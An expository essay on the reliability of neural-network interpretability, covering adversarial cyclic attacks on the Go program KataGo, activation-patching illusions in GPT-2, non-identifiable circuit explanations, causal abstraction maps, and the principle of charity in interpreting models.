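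The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule. In this *cyclic attack*, the attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The number of visits per move measures how many continuations KataGo's search explores. At 4,096 visits, KataGo was much stronger than the best human players, but the cyclic attack won 97.3% of games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

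The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game like this, often until one move before it lost the ring. A program's high confidence therefore doesn't rule out this kind of error.

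Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. Researchers who found these channels before the attack was known would have seen an unfamiliar feature, in a superhuman program, that responded to the shape of a large group, and they might easily have mistaken part of a defect for advanced knowledge.

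### Defences that new attacks defeated

KataGo's developer began to start a small share of its training games from ring positions, which soon protected it from the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. The first row below comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues:

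| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
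| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. More search often helped the defender. For example, the separately trained attack on the nine-round program won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But every defended program lost often to at least one new attack, usually another version of the ring. These versions look much alike to people and are about equally easy for them to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. Here people have a concept that the superhuman program lacks, which is the reverse of what Schut and colleagues were looking for.

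KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to use local clues to judge whether a group is safe, a method that fails on large rings. The vision transformer tested this explanation, and it was vulnerable too. It even lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against it. Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they share. This makes triangulation less useful, since programs with different architectures can share an error if they all learned by self-play.

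### What a program's strength implies about one feature

A program's rating averages over the games it usually plays, so a severe but rare fault may barely lower it. Suppose a feature guarantees a loss in one of every thousand games against equal opponents. The program would otherwise have averaged half a point in that game, so its average score falls from 0.5 to 0.4995, or about a third of an Elo point. A feature that guaranteed a loss in one game in ten would lower the rating by about 35 points. Training therefore strongly favors removing the common fault but barely favors removing the rare one. Superhuman strength is thus reasonable evidence that features which often decide moves are useful, but very weak evidence about a feature that seldom matters.

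A program's strength need not come from concepts. AlphaZero sometimes chose lines that the grandmasters considered risky, and it could manage the risk because it calculates so many continuations. Such a move may have no general idea behind it for a person or a probe to find.

The program's strength does not make an interpretability tool more accurate either. AlphaZero would play just as well if a vector found by Schut and colleagues corresponded to nothing in its computation, so its rating is not evidence about the vectors. Their tests with student networks and grandmasters do provide such evidence.

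To test whether an odd feature helps a program, researchers could run many games from positions where the feature is active, with and without suppressing it, and compare the results. The outcome also depends on the opponent. Matches between copies of KataGo, for example, would probably not have revealed its weakness with rings, because neither side would have played the moves that exploit it.

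## Interventions, predictions and explanations that fit equally well

An *ablation* removes part of a network's activity, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Suppressing a feature in a game program and counting the lost games is an example. *Activation patching* instead replaces a part's activity with what the same part produced on a different input.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain patching using the example of a language model that knows where famous landmarks are. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrite that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", changing that component's activations is enough to change the answer.

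A correlation between an activation and the answer can't establish that the activation affects the answer. Suppose an early activation c controls both the answer and another activation, a, that no later layer uses. A probe on a will predict the answer perfectly, although changing a has no effect on it. Patching a would reveal this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rank evidence on Judea Pearl's ladder, with correlations at the bottom, the effects of interventions next, and claims about what would have happened in one particular case at the top. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

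A successful patch doesn't show that the component is necessary, or that it is the only one that could change the answer. Ablation tests necessity more directly, but it can miss a component the model normally uses, because other components sometimes compensate when one is removed.

### A patch that creates its own pathway

A feature is often a direction and not a whole component, so researchers also patch single directions. Let a and b be a component's activations on two prompts, and v a direction of length 1. Patching from a into b along v gives

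b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)v.

This patch changes b only along v. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Two activations are enough to see how. Suppose the first is 1 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −1 on the Colosseum prompt, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but later layers would treat a higher value as evidence for "Paris". So a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, the difference v·a − v·b is √2, and the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to b:

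| What we patch | Activations afterwards | Evidence for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both activations | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the answer. One activation differs between the prompts but has no effect on the answer, and the patch writes part of that difference into another activation that does affect the answer but is the same on both prompts. The resulting state, (0, 1), occurs on neither prompt. The effect is real, but the intervention created the pathway that produces it, so the apparent "landmark direction" is a tool artifact.

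Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences that repeat one of two names, such as "Mary and John went out, and John handed the keys to", where the right answer is Mary. The model uses the order of the names to find the answer. The researchers used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. They applied it to an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. The layer compresses 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect anything later.

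They also searched the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In the table, the loss of preference is the fall in the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. A loss of 100% would leave no preference.

| What they patched | Loss of preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
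| Only the part of it that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant attention heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that the rest of the model doesn't use, as the diagonal would, but the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. So a successful patch in this layer is poor evidence that training put anything relevant there.

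The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. One method edits a fact by making a small permanent change to an MLP layer's weights, and earlier researchers had found that it works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated these edits by intervening on a single direction. The imitations had almost no effect without the part of that direction that later layers can't read. An edit can therefore succeed without showing where the model stored the fact.

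### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the researchers behind distributed alignment search, argues that the test for the illusion also rejects good explanations. It uses a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input x into three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃ = x. Makelov and colleagues regard h₃ as the genuine carrier of the signal, and patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. When Wu and colleagues kept only the part of that direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the patch gave just 1.8, so the test would classify the genuine direction as an illusion.

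The calculation depends on the direction's length, which is about 0.45 here but normally 1 in a patch. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but rescaling to length 1 removes it, and the patch gives 5 again. This doesn't improve the test, because the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same readable part after rescaling and also gives 5. The network's output depends on only one direction, so the test can't distinguish good patches from bad ones. An MLP layer with 768 outputs provides more information for the test.

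The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a part of a network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the axes of the toy network, the illusory direction becomes the genuine carrier and the other two become the unused pair. In a sense, the network computes x − x + x, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which copy of x is the real one. They reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP layer with other components, which seem to have different functions. They also argue that if these directions were genuine, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain strong signals that happen to cancel out, which seems unlikely.

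Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. They regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that log-odds can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with effects this size could together change the answer. Another objection is that, in the experiments on facts, the search trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. This objection seems to me right in substance but limited in scope.

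The name experiments avoided this problem by testing on new names and sentences.

Neither objection explains why a layer with random weights contains such an effective direction. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues themselves found a direction that changed 70% of answers.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often lump together as "fragility":

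| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the sample or random seed | Correlations that appear because nobody corrected for the number of tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly | A linear probe for black and white discs in the Othello network |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two circuits that both reproduce a network's answers |
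| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The test measures something other than what the researchers conclude | A probe can read sentiment, so the model is said to compute it |

The random-BERT demonstration combined estimation error with a mismatch. Larger samples, proper corrections and null models help with both, but not with non-identifiability, because the rival explanations will all fit more data of the same kind equally well.

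The paper defines an interpretability task by the questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The average error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E<sub>q</sub>[D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where q is a question about the network, such as what it would output after a given intervention, and D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is *identifiable* if only one candidate has the lowest average error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore.

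In the paper's smallest example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A candidate circuit keeps some units and fixes the others at 0:

| Input and intervention | Network | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, with B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

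All three circuits fit perfectly on ordinary inputs. Choosing the simplest would leave a tie between A and B and reject the third, which is the only one that also passes the interventions. Ablating either unit alone would suggest that it doesn't matter, because the other unit still produces the right answer.

Interventions that settle the question, such as setting A to 1 while B stays at 0, put the network in a state that no input produces, much as the diagonal patch did. Someone who only wants to know how the network handles real inputs could reasonably say that either unit is enough and stop there, but editing the network requires knowing about both. In a large model, it is also unclear in advance which interventions would distinguish the competing explanations.

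### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing explanations for a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps produce XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

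The researchers first looked for circuits that gave the right answers by themselves, and found 85. They then listed the ways to assign each neuron a logical step consistent with its activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where patching had exactly the effect each algorithm predicted. They found such places for both algorithms, 159 in total.

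The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

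These totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and two of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But the two algorithms that passed the patching test do describe different computations, and the test couldn't distinguish between them.

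Méloux and colleagues don't think a preference for simplicity would solve the problem, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node. They suggest that having several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control the network. Having several is a more serious problem for anyone asking whether a network thinks in an unfamiliar way. If a familiar and a strange algorithm both pass every test, the results aren't evidence of an alien concept, but they don't favor the familiar algorithm either, even though it is easier to read.

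### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Researchers use *causal abstraction* to test whether a network implements an algorithm. They need a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They translate the activations, change one variable, translate back and let the network continue. If the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

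*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map between them. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so a layer loses no information about the input. Another is that, for every possible output, some set of activations makes the later layers produce it. The formal definition of a match also requires the network and the algorithm to agree on ordinary inputs.

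Under these assumptions, the map can implement the algorithm even if the network does not. Each input has its own activations, so the map can identify the input from them and calculate whatever the algorithm would calculate. After the intervention, it can produce activations that make the later layers give the required output.

The experiments went further than the formal result by including networks that couldn't do the task. With flexible maps, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task in 100% of interventions. On another task, comparing items for equality, random networks scored over 80%. An earlier study had found that the first layer of a trained network matched the equality algorithm better than later layers did. This difference disappeared with more flexible maps, so conclusions about where a network does something can also depend on the map.

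Allowing only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activations but not bend them, blocks the general result. This makes the test informative, because a network can now fail it. But the restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, and some features may not be stored that way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either, since the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in a layer with random weights was linear and one-dimensional.

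As the language models in these experiments learned, simpler maps became enough for a perfect match. Comparing the simplest map that works for a trained network with the simplest that works for random copies would therefore be more informative than reporting one high score. Fitting the map on some inputs and testing it on others would also be sensible.

### Predicting what the model does next

Explanations that fit familiar inputs equally well may predict different results on new ones, so testing those predictions is another way to choose between them. It is also a good way to check simplified versions of a network, which researchers often make by keeping only the directions in which activations vary most.

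Suppose a network's answer depends on whether h₁ + 10h₂ is positive. On familiar inputs, h₁ is 1 or −1 and h₂ is 0.01 or −0.01, so a simplified network without h₂ keeps 99.99% of the variation in h₁ and h₂ and always gives the same answer as the original. If h₂ is 0.5 or −0.5 on new inputs, it alone determines the original network's answer. The simplified network still follows h₁, so it will be wrong half the time if h₁ and h₂ are unrelated. Tests on familiar inputs would not reveal this problem. The explanation of modular addition was less exposed to it because the researchers could check every possible pair of numbers.

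Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether a network's internals can be used to predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could learn to check either that a string has as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets are properly nested. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the rules gave identical answers on the training data. They give different answers on a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

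All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they split into groups on the new ones. Some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small group accepted strings that began with an opening bracket. They couldn't have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it is often wrong there.

The researchers then looked for attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings. At the end of a string, such a head distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Networks with at least one of these heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. A similar pattern held for 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. Models with a head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary verb tended to form questions by grammatical structure instead of moving the first auxiliary.

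Li and colleagues ablated every head in the bracket networks by forcing it to spread its attention evenly. Networks whose heads consistently picked out nesting errors got worse at the nesting rule, as expected. But many networks had heads that picked out errors on some strings and correct positions on others, depending on how the string ended. Those networks got better at the nesting rule after the ablation, so their heads had been interfering with the rule even though the presence of such heads predicted that a network would follow it. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads made almost no difference.

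A feature can therefore reliably predict a network's behavior without helping to cause it. The ablation also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). So finding that an ablation has no effect on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter on other inputs.

This kind of prediction needs many comparable networks whose behaviour on new inputs is already known. Someone studying one strange feature in one large model doesn't have those, but they can still choose an input on which the strange explanation and its rivals predict different answers. Adding the copyright tag to the sports car was a test of this kind, because an explanation based on the animal's shape would not have predicted the answer "horse".

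### Charity towards a competent speaker

When tests can't decide between explanations, people tend to prefer the one that makes the model look sensible. The philosophy of language has an argument for this preference. Joshi and colleagues compare interpreting a model to first contact with speakers of an unknown language, and cite Quine and Donald Davidson for the point that behaviour alone can fit several interpretations. Both philosophers also defended a principle of *charity*: if a translation makes a competent speaker say absurd things, the translation is probably wrong. For example, if our dictionary has a farmer reporting a drought whenever it rains heavily, we should check the dictionary before questioning the farmer's judgement.

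The principle is reasonable because competence is evidence against constant error. A farmer who regularly mistook rain for drought would lose crops, so if a new dictionary implies that a successful farmer does this, the dictionary is more likely to be wrong than the farmer. A network's accuracy supports a similar inference. This would have helped with the Othello network, whose record of the board looked needlessly complicated because researchers first labelled the pieces by colour instead of as "mine" and "yours".

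The horse classifier shows how the same reasoning can fail. The map that highlighted a corner of the picture was right, but a charitable reader would have rejected it because the classifier recognised horses well. Relying on the corner worked well on photographs from that collection, though it seems absurd to someone who wants to recognise horses anywhere. The brittle patterns behind some adversarial examples also predict the right labels, so a model's high accuracy isn't evidence that it doesn't use them.

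We should therefore assume less when we interpret a network charitably than when we interpret a human speaker. We can expect a network to do something that works on data like its training data, so we can reject an explanation under which it would have been guessing. But its methods may not make sense to us or work on other kinds of data. We can usually expect more of people because they have to cope with changing conditions in a world we share, and because we can ask them what they meant.

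A network can also perform well even if some of its parts do not help. The heads that interfered with the nesting rule were in networks that followed it, and KataGo played superhuman Go while misjudging large rings. A reader who assumed that every feature of a successful network helps it succeed would misinterpret both results.

The principle of charity is hardest to apply to an alien concept, because any description of it in existing words may sound absurd. We would be right to suspect the translation, but there might be no better one available.
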